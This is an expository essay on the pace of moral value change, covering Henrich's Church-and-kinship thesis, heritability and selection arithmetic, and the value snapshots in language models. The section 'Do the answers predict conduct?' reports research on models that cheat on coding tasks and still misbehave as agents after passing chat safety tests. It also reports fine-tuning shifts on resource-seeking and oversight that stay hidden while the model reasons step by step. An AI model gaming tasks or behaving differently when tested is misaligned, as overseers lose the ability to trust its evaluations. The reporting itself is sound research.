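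He based his own estimate of Roman cousin marriage on gravestones. First cousins who marry share a family name from birth only if their fathers are brothers, which is one of the four types of first-cousin marriage. He therefore took the share of couples with matching names, removed those that were probably coincidences, and multiplied by four. This gave 25 per cent for Spain, 29 per cent for northern Italy and 72 per cent for Noricum, roughly modern Austria.

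The figure for Noricum is hard to believe, and it shows how easily the method can go wrong. Henrich had to guess what share of the matches were coincidences, and he chose 90 per cent where many unrelated people shared a name and 10 per cent elsewhere. Because he multiplied by four, any mistake grew too. If 3 per cent of couples shared a name by chance and he failed to remove them, his estimate would be 12 points too high. The gravestones give some reason to doubt that cousin marriage was rare, but they can't show how common it was.

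Kinship terms provide more indirect evidence. In English, "sister-in-law" means a sister under Church law, which forbade marriage to her. Henrich reports that German dialects also adopted new terms for in-laws, except for Yiddish, the dialect of German Jews. This suggests that the Church influenced how people thought about their relatives, though people can change their vocabulary without changing whom they marry.

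### Did people follow the rules?

Bishops could not prevent every marriage between cousins, even within 100 kilometres of their seats. Enforcement was probably stricter in the Carolingian Empire, whose rulers worked with the Church to impose the marriage rules, than where local lords had no interest in them. Schulz and colleagues repeated their regional analysis using membership of the empire in 814 instead of distance to a bishopric, and the results held.

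Uneven enforcement could bias the results in either direction. If enforcement was largely random, some regions with a long Church history hardly experienced the bans, and the study would underestimate their effect. But Passmore and Watts point out that the country-level measure counts only the time when a Christian ruler had adopted the Church's marriage policies. Rulers may have adopted them more readily where kinship was already loose, and the study would then overestimate the effect. The regional measure is less prone to this problem because it uses only the locations of bishoprics, although the Church may also have expanded first into places that suited it.

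### How many independent cases are there?

Mexico, Colombia and Peru all have long exposure to the Church and fairly loose kinship, but they inherited much of their language, religion and law from Spain, so counting them as three separate confirmations exaggerates the evidence.

Passmore and Watts reanalysed data from 148 countries, using a family tree of languages to account for shared history. Without this adjustment, each century under the Western Church was associated with a kinship index 0.23 SD lower, almost exactly as in the original study. With the adjustment, the difference was only 0.06 SD (95 per cent interval 0.01 to 0.10).

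The smaller estimate implies a much weaker link between the Church and attitudes through kinship. In the original figures, 500 years under the Western Church was associated with a kinship index 1.2 SD lower, and each SD of kinship was associated with a difference of 0.08 to 0.12 SD in the attitudes of immigrants' children. Multiplying the two gives a difference of roughly 0.10 to 0.14 SD through kinship. With Passmore and Watts's estimate, 500 years is associated with an index only 0.3 SD lower, and the difference in attitudes falls to between 0.02 and 0.04 SD, which would be very hard to notice.

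Henrich objects that the adjustment removes part of the effect it should measure. The Church and its languages often spread together, for example when English speakers conquered Wales and Ireland, so comparing only countries with different linguistic histories ignores one of the ways the Church's influence grew. He also notes that the original study allowed for similarities between neighbouring countries, but that correction only widened the margins of error and left the estimated effect unchanged. It therefore does not address the worry that a shared history produced both loose kinship and Church exposure. The true figure probably lies between the two estimates.

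Henrich regards the comparison between countries as his weakest evidence and prefers the one between European regions. Some of the regional evidence depends on which places are included. Fenggang Yang, another contributor to the debate over the book, noticed that one of the graphs linking cousin marriage to psychology in Italy, Spain, France and Turkey would show no relationship without Turkey. Turkey was never under the Western Church, but it also differs from the other three countries in many other ways. Without Turkey, the share of regional variation in cousin marriage explained by Church exposure falls from 77 to 41 per cent.

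### Could wealth or the state explain it instead?

People today often rely less on relatives once they can earn wages and move for work, so markets might have loosened European kinship without the Church. Henrich answers that Europe was poorer and less urban than China or the Islamic world when its kinship ties began to weaken, so wealth cannot explain why the change came first in Europe. This is a good argument about how the change began, but it leaves open how much of today's difference is due to the Church and how much to the later growth of markets.

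Strong states could also have replaced clans by offering protection and courts. Schulz and colleagues tried to rule out some such explanations by adjusting their regional comparison for Roman roads, population density in the year 500, medieval universities and monasteries, and people's education and income. Church exposure usually remained significant. They accept, though, that the Church may have influenced people in ways unrelated to marriage, and that there is no decisive natural experiment in history.

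Henrich describes a study in the Democratic Republic of Congo in which Augustin Bergeron compared people from the same ethnic group who lived in the same city but whose ancestral villages were at different distances from old Christian missions. Those from villages nearer a mission had weaker kinship ties and different moral attitudes. This supports the claim that Christian institutions can loosen kinship, but missionaries also brought new beliefs, and often schools, so marriage rules may not have been the reason.

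The anthropologist Agustín Fuentes criticised Henrich's book for saying very little about colonialism and slavery. This omission matters for moral weightings because Europeans and Americans who praised universal rights often denied them to most of humanity. The American Declaration of Independence, for example, proclaimed rights that enslaved people were denied. A person may give fairness great weight and still apply it to only a few people, so a shift from loyalty to fairness does not guarantee equal concern for everyone.

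### What tempo does the account imply?

The account covers about a thousand years, but its evidence about people's psychology comes almost entirely from the last few decades. Suppose the average European became one SD more impartial between 500 and 1500, which would be a very large change. The average pace would be 0.01 SD a decade, or 0.07 SD over a life of 70 years. If the whole change took place between 1000 and 1300, the pace would be about 0.03 SD a decade. By Zakharin and Bates's figures, cohort replacement could produce at most 0.13 SD a decade, about four times that pace.

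The regional result of 0.1 SD for 1,000 years is the difference that remains today between regions that joined the Church early and late, not the speed at which values changed. All of Europe was Christian by 1500, and migration, schools and national media could have made its regions more alike in the five centuries since. The original differences may therefore have been much larger.

Marriage customs can also change quickly. Henrich gives the example of some Mormons, who adopted polygyny within a few years in the nineteenth century because their prophet, Joseph Smith, said God had commanded it. Medieval people's values could have changed in a similar burst and then stayed the same for centuries. Studies that compare medieval institutions with modern attitudes cannot detect such a burst. Mohammad Atari, a psychologist who has worked with Henrich, calls this kind of comparison a "then-and-now"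 approach (Atari, in *The Why and How of Historical Psychology*). He warns that it needs stricter controls and more evidence than a continuous record would, because what happened in between is unknown.

### Historical psychology and the test outside Europe

Atari and Henrich want psychologists to use texts to fill that gap, an approach they call historical psychology. One of their examples is a study of American newspapers since 1840, which used a word list to measure how strictly people expected each other to follow social norms. Strictness declined over the long term but rose during economic downturns, by 0.06 standard deviations for each percentage point of unemployment. Atari and Henrich recommend checking such measures against surveys, which is impossible for the Middle Ages.

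Atari, Henrich and Schulz (2025) argue in *The Chronospatial Revolution in Psychology* that psychology has to study both time and place, because it has mostly ignored history and relied on a narrow range of countries. Muthukrishna and colleagues had already suggested that a past society can differ from ours as much as a foreign one does, and that the differences between living generations are only a small part of the variation over history. If they are right, surveys of living people greatly understate how far moral weightings can change. This is plausible, but it rests mainly on a theory of how cultures evolve, since no one has comparable moral scores for people who lived centuries ago.

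China is a natural place to test Henrich's account because it has more than 2,000 years of writing in Classical Chinese and the medieval Church never regulated its families. Atari and Henrich say Classical Chinese deserves more attention, along with Sanskrit, Persian, Greek and Latin. Henrich and his students have already studied more than a thousand years of Chinese records on divination and rain-making, and concluded that people saw gods and spirits as beings they could bribe or threaten.

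To test the theory, researchers could compare the language of loyalty, obedience and impartial fairness in Latin and Chinese texts written between 500 and 1500. If the theory is right, the Latin texts should show a shift towards impartial fairness that the Chinese ones lack, and the shift should begin earlier in regions that came under the Church earlier. A similar shift in both would suggest a shared cause, such as the growth of trade. The comparison would be difficult because churchmen wrote most of the surviving European texts, while scholars or officials wrote most of the Chinese ones. A monk who had given up family life might write very little about loyalty to cousins, even if nearby villagers still lived by it.

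## How fast do moral weightings move, and could genes move them?

From Henrich's account, we can only guess how fast morals changed in medieval Europe, but the records for recent decades are better. Most of the results that can be converted to a common unit show changes of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations (SD) a decade. Moral weightings seem to be partly heritable, but natural selection could hardly change them that fast.

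### The available rates

To compare survey percentages with questionnaire scores, we convert them into standard deviations (SD). We assume that Americans' disapproval of premarital sex follows a bell curve, and that people call it wrong if their disapproval is above a fixed cut-off. In 1972, 47 per cent called it wrong, which puts the cut-off 0.08 SD above the average. By 2024 only 20 per cent did, which puts it 0.84 SD above. Average disapproval therefore fell by 0.76 SD in 52 years, or about 0.15 SD a decade. The table uses the same method for the other survey questions.

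| What changed | Where and when | Change per decade | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding foundations, if the whole age gap is a cohort effect | UK and US, one survey each | −0.13 SD | Endorsement |
| Naming obedience as important in children | Australia, 1981 to 2018 | −0.17 SD | Endorsement |
| Naming obedience as important in children | Pakistan, 1997 to 2018 | +0.21 SD | Endorsement |
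| Calling premarital sex wrong | US, 1972 to 2024 | −0.15 SD | Endorsement, one issue |
| Calling same-sex relations wrong | US, 1990 to 2020 | At least −0.4 SD | Endorsement, one issue |
| Individualistic practices and values | 78 countries, 51 years | +2.4 per cent | Behaviour and endorsement |
| *Book language* | | | |
| Purity words | English-language books, 1900 to 2007 | −2.5 index points | Mention only |
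| Loyalty words | English-language books, 1900 to 2007 | +2.3 index points | Mention only |
| Care and fairness words | American books, 1800s to 1990s | −0.8 per cent | Mention only |

The first row is the only one that uses a moral foundations questionnaire, but it shows the upper limit calculated earlier, a change nobody has observed. The other survey rows show changes that did happen, but each relies on a single question. Answers to a single question contain a lot of random error, which widens the spread between people and makes a shift look smaller in SDs than it was.

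A rate of 0.13 SD a decade is slow over a lifetime but fast by historical standards. Egypt and New Zealand differ by about two SDs on purity, and a country changing at that rate would take about 150 years to move that far.

### Why short intervals give fast rates

In the Gallup poll, acceptance of having a baby outside marriage fell by 0.24 SD in one year, a rate of 2.4 SD a decade. Binding scores change even faster over their seasonal cycle. They swing by 0.2 SD in three months, a rate of 8 SD a decade, but return to where they started a few months later.

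Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, found the same pattern in objects. He collected 573 rates of change from the archaeological record, such as the width of stone projectile points and the thickness of pots, and 503 rates of change in animals' bodies. He measured them all in darwins:

rate = (ln *x*₂ − ln *x*₁) ÷ time in millions of years,

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the average sizes at the start and end. Suppose a people's pots thicken from 6.0 to 6.6 millimetres in 100 years. The rate is 0.095 ÷ 0.0001, or about 950 darwins. If the pots then stay the same for 900 years, the rate over the whole millennium is only 95.

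Rates measured over long intervals are slower partly because those intervals include pauses and reversals. Another reason is that the thickness of a useful pot has a limit, as does a questionnaire score, while the time in the formula can grow forever.

In Perreault's data, the typical rate of cultural change falls to about a quarter when it is measured over an interval ten times longer. Nobody has tested whether moral weightings follow this pattern, but it shows why extrapolating from short-term rates is risky. At 0.13 SD a decade, binding scores would fall by 13 SD in 1,000 years, which is impossible on a five-point scale. If the rate slowed as it does for artefacts, they would fall by about 2.5 SD. Because longer intervals can produce lower measured rates, a slower average over the Middle Ages than over recent decades is not good evidence that moral change has sped up.

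### Is culture faster than biology?

Perreault compared rates of cultural and biological change over equal intervals. Over one year, artefacts typically changed by 2.2 per cent and animals' bodies by about 1.5 per cent. Over 1,000 years, the figures were 42 and 6 per cent. Culture also changed faster per generation, counting a human generation as 20 years.

Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues seemed to contradict this in 2020. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, they tracked 17,094 American hit songs, 2,210 car models, 2,203 nineteenth-century novels and 170,577 articles from the *British Medical Journal*. They found that traits such as loud guitars, engine power and the topics of the novels changed about as fast as traits in Darwin's finches and several moths and snails. Leroi explained that fashions fluctuate around an average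 that shifts slowly.

The two results are compatible. In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), Perreault pointed out that the animals in the newer study have generations of about a year. If novels change as fast as moths, they change much faster than humans, whose generations last decades. Leroi agreed that even the slowest-changing cultural objects in his study evolve faster than human biology. He also expected that computers, which the study left out, would have changed very fast.

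Neither study measured morals. But if most culture changes faster than human biology, a moral trend that lasts only a few generations is more likely to be cultural than genetic.

### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders predict how selection will change a trait with a short formula:

*R* = *h*² × *S*.

*R* is the response, the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. *S* is the selection differential, the difference between the parents' average and the whole population's average, counting each parent once per child. *h*² is the trait's heritability. Suppose a herd averages 20 litres of milk a day, a farmer breeds only from animals whose expected yield averages 24, and heritability is 0.3. The next generation should average 20 + 0.3 × 4 = 21.2 litres.

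The formula needs narrow-sense heritability, which counts only the genetic effects that add together. *Greater climate change adaptation potential in populations of Quercus macrocarpa*, a study of bur oaks, explains that offspring do not necessarily inherit effects that depend on particular combinations of genes.

For moral weightings, the calculation can run backwards. An age gap of 0.78 SD over 62 years comes to 0.377 SD in a 30-year generation. If genes had to produce a fall of that size, and heritability were 0.4, then

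*S* = 0.377 ÷ 0.4 = 0.94 SD.

The average parent would have to score 0.94 SD below the population's average on the binding foundations. This would happen, for example, if the highest-scoring 58 per cent of people had no children and everyone else had families of equal size.

### What twin studies found

Zakharin and Bates (2022) combined two twin studies with 2,020 participants. They estimated heritability at 66 per cent for what the binding foundations have in common, 49 per cent for the individualizing foundations, and 40 per cent for a general tendency to score high on every foundation. Care, fairness and purity also showed genetic influences of their own, but loyalty and authority did not. People may learn to weight loyalty and authority differently, though the short questionnaires could have missed a genetic influence.

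Smith and Hatemi (2020), in *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?*, reanalysed the data from the disputed Australian twin study and found much lower heritability. They deliberately set up the analysis to favour a genetic explanation, for instance by dropping questions on which fraternal twins were at least as alike as identical twins. Even so, heritability reached only 12 to 14 per cent with the ten-question version and 23 to 24 per cent with the 20-question version, and models without any genetic influence fitted equally well.

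Part of the disagreement comes from random error, which Zakharin and Bates's model separates out. In a model that does not, a true heritability of 66 per cent would appear as about 47 per cent, given the reliability of 0.706 that Haidt calculated for the longer scales. That is still twice Smith and Hatemi's highest figure, so the heritability of the foundations remains uncertain.

Other measures of morality give firmer results. Smith and Hatemi found consistent heritability in answers to moral dilemmas. PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* reports heritability estimates of 58 per cent for a commitment to everyone's welfare without favouritism and 42 per cent for willingness to harm some people for a greater good.

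Heritability estimates can also include effects that do not belong in the breeder's equation. *Family environments shape authoritarian traits differently than dominance preferences* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of 1,440 German families in which authoritarianism depended partly on combinations of genes. People who valued conformity also tended to marry each other and raise their children to conform, so the children received both the genes and the upbringing.

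The table shows what each estimate would require. The last column assumes that people have two children on average, with an SD of 1.5. *S* then equals 0.75 times the correlation between moral scores and number of children, so it cannot exceed 0.75 SD. *The evolution of hormones and person perception* calls this kind of ceiling the "opportunity for selection".

| Heritability | Distance of parents from the average | Correlation needed with number of children |
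|---|---|---|
| 0.24 (Smith and Hatemi's highest) | 1.57 SD | Impossible |
| 0.40 (illustration) | 0.94 SD | Impossible |
| 0.66 (Zakharin and Bates) | 0.57 SD | 0.76 |
| 1.00 (theoretical maximum) | 0.38 SD | 0.50 |

A correlation of 0.76 would mean that moral scores accounted for more than half of the variation in family size, leaving less than half for infertility, income, contraception, a partner's wishes and everything else.

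### Selection in modern populations

Selection on moral values today is weak, and in the United States it seems to favour conservatives. Fieder and Huber (2018), in *Political Attitude and Fertility*, found that more conservative Americans in the General Social Survey had more children. After adjusting for age, education, income and religious attendance, moderates had about 17 per cent more children than people who called themselves extremely liberal. If those groups are two SDs apart in ideology, the selection differential is about 0.08 SD. Even if binding scores matched ideology perfectly, that is only a seventh of the 0.57 SD that the most favourable twin estimate requires. It would also push binding scores up. Adjusting for religious attendance may hide some of the selection, so the upward push is probably stronger without that adjustment.

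Genetic data also suggest slow change. In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) calculated 33 polygenic scores for 409,629 British people of European descent. Each score adds up many small genetic influences on a trait such as height or educational attainment. Several average scores rose or fell by about 0.05 SD across 30 years of births, and some of that change may reflect emigration or who volunteered for the study.

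None of the polygenic scores was for moral foundations. The underlying genetic influences would have to shift by about 0.46 SD to produce a fall of 0.377 SD in binding scores, given a heritability of 0.66. That is nine times as large as the shifts in the British data. Polygenic scores capture only part of the genetic influence on a trait, so the true shifts may have been larger, but even tripling them would give only about a third of the shift needed.

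Family size can affect a population's values without any genetic change, because children learn from their parents. *Demographic processes constrain global growth in gender egalitarianism* (2026) notes that people with more egalitarian views on gender tend to have fewer children, and that parents pass on their attitudes through both upbringing and genes. Differences in fertility could therefore slow the spread of egalitarian views. Beheim and Baldini (2012) offer an equation that divides any change in a population's average into contributions from births, transmission from parents to children, deaths, immigration, emigration and changes within individuals.

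### Why heritable traits can still change quickly

Genes account for roughly 80 per cent of the differences in height between people in rich countries. Yet the average height of young European men rose by about 11 centimetres between the 1870s and the 1970s, probably mainly because of better food and fewer childhood infections. The standard deviation (SD) of height is about 7 centimetres, so the average rose by about 0.16 SD a decade, close to the rates for moral attitudes.

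Heritability describes why people within a population differ from each other, and it does not limit how far the population's average can move. If a better diet makes everyone 5 centimetres taller, tall families are still taller than short ones, identical twins are still more alike than fraternal twins, and heritability is unchanged. Similarly, if every school in a country stopped teaching children to defer to their elders, average authority scores could fall a long way while the children with the strongest inherited leaning towards deference still scored highest.

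Culture can move a heritable trait against natural selection. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* notes that selection strongly favoured women who had children early, but the age at first birth rose markedly in Europe and the United States in the late twentieth century.

Fast change in moral weightings therefore does not refute the claim that people evolved a capacity for each foundation. Children born in 1870 had much the same capacity to grow as children born in 1970, but they lived in worse conditions. Fast change does not support the claim either, because minds with no special readiness for purity or authority could also learn new values from their surroundings. Better evidence would come from experiments like the one in which monkeys learned to fear snakes but not flowers.

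### Did relaxed selection weaken group values?

Some researchers nevertheless think that genetic change has altered moral values since the Industrial Revolution. In *Moral foundations tracked over 200 years of lexicographic data, and their predictors*, Woodley of Menie, Figueredo and colleagues (2022) give the genetic explanation mentioned earlier for the changes in British and other English-language books. They argue that fewer people died young as wealth and sanitation improved, so selection removed fewer harmful mutations. Some of these mutations supposedly weaken group cohesion, even among people who do not carry them. The evidence that mutations can affect non-carriers comes mainly from animals. In one experiment, normal mice began to show autism-like behaviour after living with mice that lacked a particular gene.

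The first step is partly plausible. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* (2026) reports that early deaths were an important source of selection until recently, and that widespread birth control eventually reduced the scope for selection further. But *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* argues that selection continues in industrial societies, and Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui found selection on 23 of their 33 polygenic scores.

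To test the rest of the argument, Woodley of Menie and colleagues compared three measures.

- **Group values.** They subtracted individualizing from binding language in Google Books from 1800 to 1999, and named the result Asabiyyah, after the historian Ibn Khaldun's term for group cohesion.
- **Competition between groups.** They combined deaths in war, the English-speaking countries' share of world population, and the frequency of ten words that Charles Darwin used for altruism.
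- **Mutations.** They combined rates of left-handedness, body mass index and facial asymmetry in the United States.

Group language declined over time, and it declined more as the mutation measure rose. Competition between groups had hardly any direct effect once the model included the mutation measure.

The study contains no genetic data, so its conclusion depends on whether its mutation measure tracks mutations. That measure correlates at 0.99 with left-handedness. Left-handedness became more common in the twentieth century largely because teachers and parents stopped forcing children to write with their right hands. People also became heavier as food became cheaper and work less physical. Woodley of Menie and colleagues accept that other causes may explain most of these trends, and say it is enough if mutations explain some of them. But the part that correlates with changes in language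 could then have nothing to do with mutations.

Many things rose between 1825 and 1985, the years the model covers. Woodley of Menie and colleagues added the calendar year to the model, but that removes only a steady trend. The growth of schooling or cities could pass the same test if it sped up and slowed down at similar times. Another problem is that the competition measure uses Darwin's altruism words, which include "obedience", so the study uses moral words from Google Books to help predict other moral words from the same source.

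Their neat division between binding and individualizing language is also doubtful. Loyalty, authority and purity each correlated with the binding measure at 0.985 or higher, so they rose and fell almost together. Wheeler and colleagues, by contrast, found loyalty words rising as purity words fell, and Jetter found loyalty and authority words rising in British books.

The choice of words probably explains much of this conflict. Woodley of Menie and colleagues kept the words that best followed the overall trend of their own list. If six loyalty words become rarer and four become more common, dropping the four leaves a very consistent list that shows loyalty in decline, although the full list was divided. Once each list follows a single long trend, any two lists will correlate strongly, either positively or negatively. The selection does not determine which way each list moves, so the decline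 of all three binding lists is still some evidence for a shift in language, but it cannot show that the foundations always move together.

Their starting list also includes "war", "kill" and "attack", which the dictionary lists as violations of care. If those words were kept in the selection, an increase in writing about war would count as a shift towards individualizing morality, even though, according to the theory, war should strengthen group values.

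Even a real decline in binding language would not be evidence of a genetic cause. Only about seven generations separate 1800 from 1999, and spillover from mutation carriers to everyone else is meant to explain how mutations could change values so quickly. But people also copy their neighbours' values without any mutations, and both processes would produce the same trend in books. Telling them apart would require DNA from people born in different decades and evidence that particular mutations affect moral weightings.

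## Which period's values do language models carry?

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote at particular times. The record of a period's values that a model acquires this way is its value snapshot. Moral weightings seem to shift by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations a decade, so a snapshot should remain a fair guide to them for several years, though opinions on some issues change much faster. Current models' answers emphasize care and fairness more than the average American does, and loyalty, authority and purity less. Those values are difficult to date because training combines text from many periods with the judgments of a much smaller group of people.

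### How a model acquires its snapshot

In pretraining, the first of two main training phases, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. The collection usually includes some old novels, scriptures and laws, but most of it comes from the web, which dates only from the 1990s. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, estimate that they could gather well over a trillion tokens of historical text. A trillion of those tokens added to 15 trillion tokens of web text would make up about 6 per cent of the total.

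Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The next step is preference optimization, in which developers collect pairs of answers, with one in each pair marked as better, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the better ones. People or another AI model can mark the answers, and some developers also use written guidelines, as Anthropic does in Constitutional AI. Far fewer people write the examples and guidelines than wrote the pretraining text, and they work within a few years of each other.

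### Which stage sets a model's opinions?

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four models through post-training to find out when their opinions formed. These were fairly small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). At many points during training, the researchers asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. Another model, GPT-4o, estimated the probability that each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these estimates and agreed with 92 per cent.

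Supervised fine-tuning had a large and rapid effect that depended on the example answers. When the researchers trained the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, and the change was almost complete after 9 per cent of the training. Training on Alpaca, a set of tasks and answers generated by a model, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive one by 0.15. These shifts matched the examples, since about 72 per cent of the relevant ones in WildChat were neutral and 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive.

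Both datasets were built to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold particular opinions. WildChat also shows how a newer model can pick up an older one's habits. GPT-3.5 often declined to take sides, and models trained on its conversations years later did the same. A model's opinions may therefore come from a different period than its pretraining text.

Preference optimization changed opinions much less when the researchers used two standard sets of paired answers. The better and worse answers usually took the same position and differed mainly in style, so they provided little signal for changing the model's position. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, which slightly understates it, because one method raised the probability of supportive answers about climate action by 0.27, more than Alpaca had raised it for immigration.

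They then created 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite positions. Direct preference optimization, a common method, raised the model's support for immigration by 0.53 when the supportive answers were marked as better, but moved it only partway toward opposition when the opposing answers were marked as better. Another method, proximal policy optimization, had almost no effect in either direction, because it penalises the model for departing from what it learned in fine-tuning.

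These are opinions on issues, and such opinions can change while the weight given to a moral foundation stays the same. The study also deliberately left out pretraining, which could still determine how a model distinguishes between moral concerns.

### Finding the foundations inside a model

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looked for the effects of pretraining inside 14 models. A model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers for about 200 short scenarios per foundation. One of the care scenarios, for example, describes someone mocking a disabled person. To find a "direction" for care, they averaged the numbers for the care scenarios and subtracted the average for other scenarios. A text scores highly on this direction if the model represents it similarly to the care scenarios.

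The researchers tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had already labelled by moral foundation. In all seven models that had only been pretrained, posts about each of the five foundations scored higher on the matching direction than comparison posts did. Post-training strengthened some directions and weakened others. For example, it made care more distinct in one Llama model and all five foundations less distinct in one Qwen model.

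The directions also affect what a model writes. The researchers added each direction to a model's internal numbers while it answered the MFQ-2, the newer Moral Foundations Questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose roughly in proportion to the amount they added. This result is good evidence that the directions are related to the foundations and that pretraining alone can produce them.

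Yu and colleagues also argue that their results support the view that morality has several foundations, against Kurt Gray's view that it all comes down to harm. That conclusion is less secure, because they chose the five categories in advance and a model can probably separate any five subjects that people write about in different words. The separation was also modest in places. The threshold required only that a post about a foundation outscore a comparison post more than 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

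A model can have a clear direction for a moral foundation even if that foundation has little influence on its answers, just as a lawyer can recognise treason instantly without caring much about loyalty. Authority was the most distinct of the five foundations in these models and loyalty the least, but the study did not measure how much each foundation affects the models' answers.

### What do models' moral profiles look like?

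*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) measured models' moral priorities more directly. Kirgis gave 21 models 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour and asked them to rate each from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). In one loyalty item, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Kirgis then compared the models' ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans.

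The models ranked the kinds of offence in roughly the same order as the Americans did, but rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as worse and violations of loyalty, authority and purity as less bad. The gap was largest for loyalty, especially in OpenAI's models. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings.

Kirgis suggests that the loyalty items may often set loyalty against honesty, which developers train models to value. The employee's joke, for example, may be true. A low rating could therefore reflect a high weight on honesty rather than a low weight on loyalty. Models from the same developer tended to resemble each other, which suggests that post-training is a cause, but the study could not test this.

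The human ratings come from research published in 2015, so changes among Americans since then could explain some of the gap between them and the models. If loyalty, authority and purity fell at the highest rate consistent with Zakharin and Bates's age differences, Americans in 2025 would score about 0.13 SD lower on them than in 2015. The models would then be slightly closer to today's Americans than they appear.

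Younger people and liberals of every age also score lower on these three foundations, so the profile doesn't show by itself that a model carries younger people's values. A model could have this profile because its training text is recent, because the people who wrote the text or the example answers lean liberal, or because its developer trained it to avoid cruelty. Earlier research also found that models' answers are closest to those of WEIRD populations, so their values reflect place as well as period.

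In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) tested models on six platforms with moral scenarios and found mostly stable moral profiles, both within each model and between models. This is compatible with Kirgis's results if models share a general pattern but differ in degree.

New generations of a model might still bring new values. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), a 2026 study by Naser traced changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models. Kaplan objects that this and similar studies do not state how small a change they can detect. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so two tests of an unchanged model rarely give identical scores. If its care score varies by 0.1 points between tests, a 0.1-point difference between last year's edition and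 this year's would be little evidence of a change in values.

*The Moving Target*, an audit of three successive generations from each of four families of open models, found that scores changed from one generation to the next by more than chance would explain. Its tests measured trustworthiness, though, so it does not show whether the weight of any moral foundation changed.

### Do the answers predict conduct?

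Even a precise profile describes only how a model answers a certain kind of question. Kirgis cites research that found models' answers to the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire were significantly inconsistent with their ratings of concrete scenarios. For example, a model might give authority a low score in the abstract but condemn a girl who takes the car against her father's orders.

The difference between a model's answers and its actions can be larger. Kaplan describes an experiment on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved in other ways. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, its answers in chat tests looked good, but it still misbehaved when carrying out tasks on its own as an agent.

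Kaplan also found that a change of settings can hide a shift in a model's tendencies. He fine-tuned a model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and asked it about matters such as gaining resources and accepting human oversight. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, its answers looked no different from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when as much as three-quarters of the advice was harmful. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the answers got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose.

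Neither experiment involved the moral foundations. Researchers could test them by checking whether models with low loyalty scores are more likely to reveal an employer's secrets when acting as agents. Until then, the published profiles are best read as descriptions of the models' stated judgments.

### How well do models represent changing societies?

People also use models to learn what others value, and some researchers use them in place of survey respondents. A model could have up-to-date values of its own but an outdated picture of what people in Turkey think, or the reverse. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested the accuracy of such pictures by comparing four models' descriptions of 40 countries with World Values Survey results from about 1999 to 2023. Each country had taken part in three or four rounds of the survey.

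The researchers used ten survey measures that place a country on a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values and covers religion, obedience and family norms. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance, gender equality and political participation. For each question, they asked a model what share of a country's adults would choose each answer. They asked ten times and averaged the results, with and without naming a year.

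| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from a country's latest survey | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Countries for which the latest survey fits best | 36% | 42% | about 57% | about 57% |
| Average lag of the best-fitting survey behind the latest | 7.0 years | 6.0 years | 4.5 years | 4.7 years |
| Share of real change shown, countries with steady trends | 45% | 58% | 56% | 68% |
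| Reversals reproduced, out of six | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The distances in the first row are fairly small compared with the 0.40 units between the average country and the centre of the map. When the question named no country, the models' answers were further from the survey results, at 0.49 to 0.62 units, so the models clearly distinguish one society from another. Accuracy varied between countries, with an average error of 0.09 for Iran and 0.40 for Thailand. Four of the five worst results were for Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan.

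To measure the lag, the researchers took answers to questions that named a country but no year, found the survey round closest to each answer, and counted the years between that round and the country's latest one. For a country last surveyed in 2018, a lag of 4.5 to 7 years would mean that the model's answers reflect the country's values from between 2011 and 2014. An answer given in 2026 would therefore be at least 12 years out of date.

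Some of this lag may be an artefact, because random errors can make a model's answers fit an earlier survey best, but there is no survey after the latest for them to fit. If the best-fitting survey were chosen by pure chance, it would be the latest one for about 30 per cent of countries, and the average lag would be about 1.2 survey rounds. The observed lags were 0.67 to 0.97 rounds, and the latest survey fit Claude's answers best for 36 per cent of countries, which is not far above chance. But when the researchers averaged the distances over countries, all four models' answers were closest to the latest round, and the fit became steadily worse for older rounds. The values in the models' answers are evidently recent, but their exact age is uncertain.

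A seven-year lag matters little for a value that moves by 0.13 SD a decade, because the error would be only 0.09 SD. The error would be at least 0.28 SD for American opinion on same-sex relations, which moved by at least 0.4 SD a decade after 1990.

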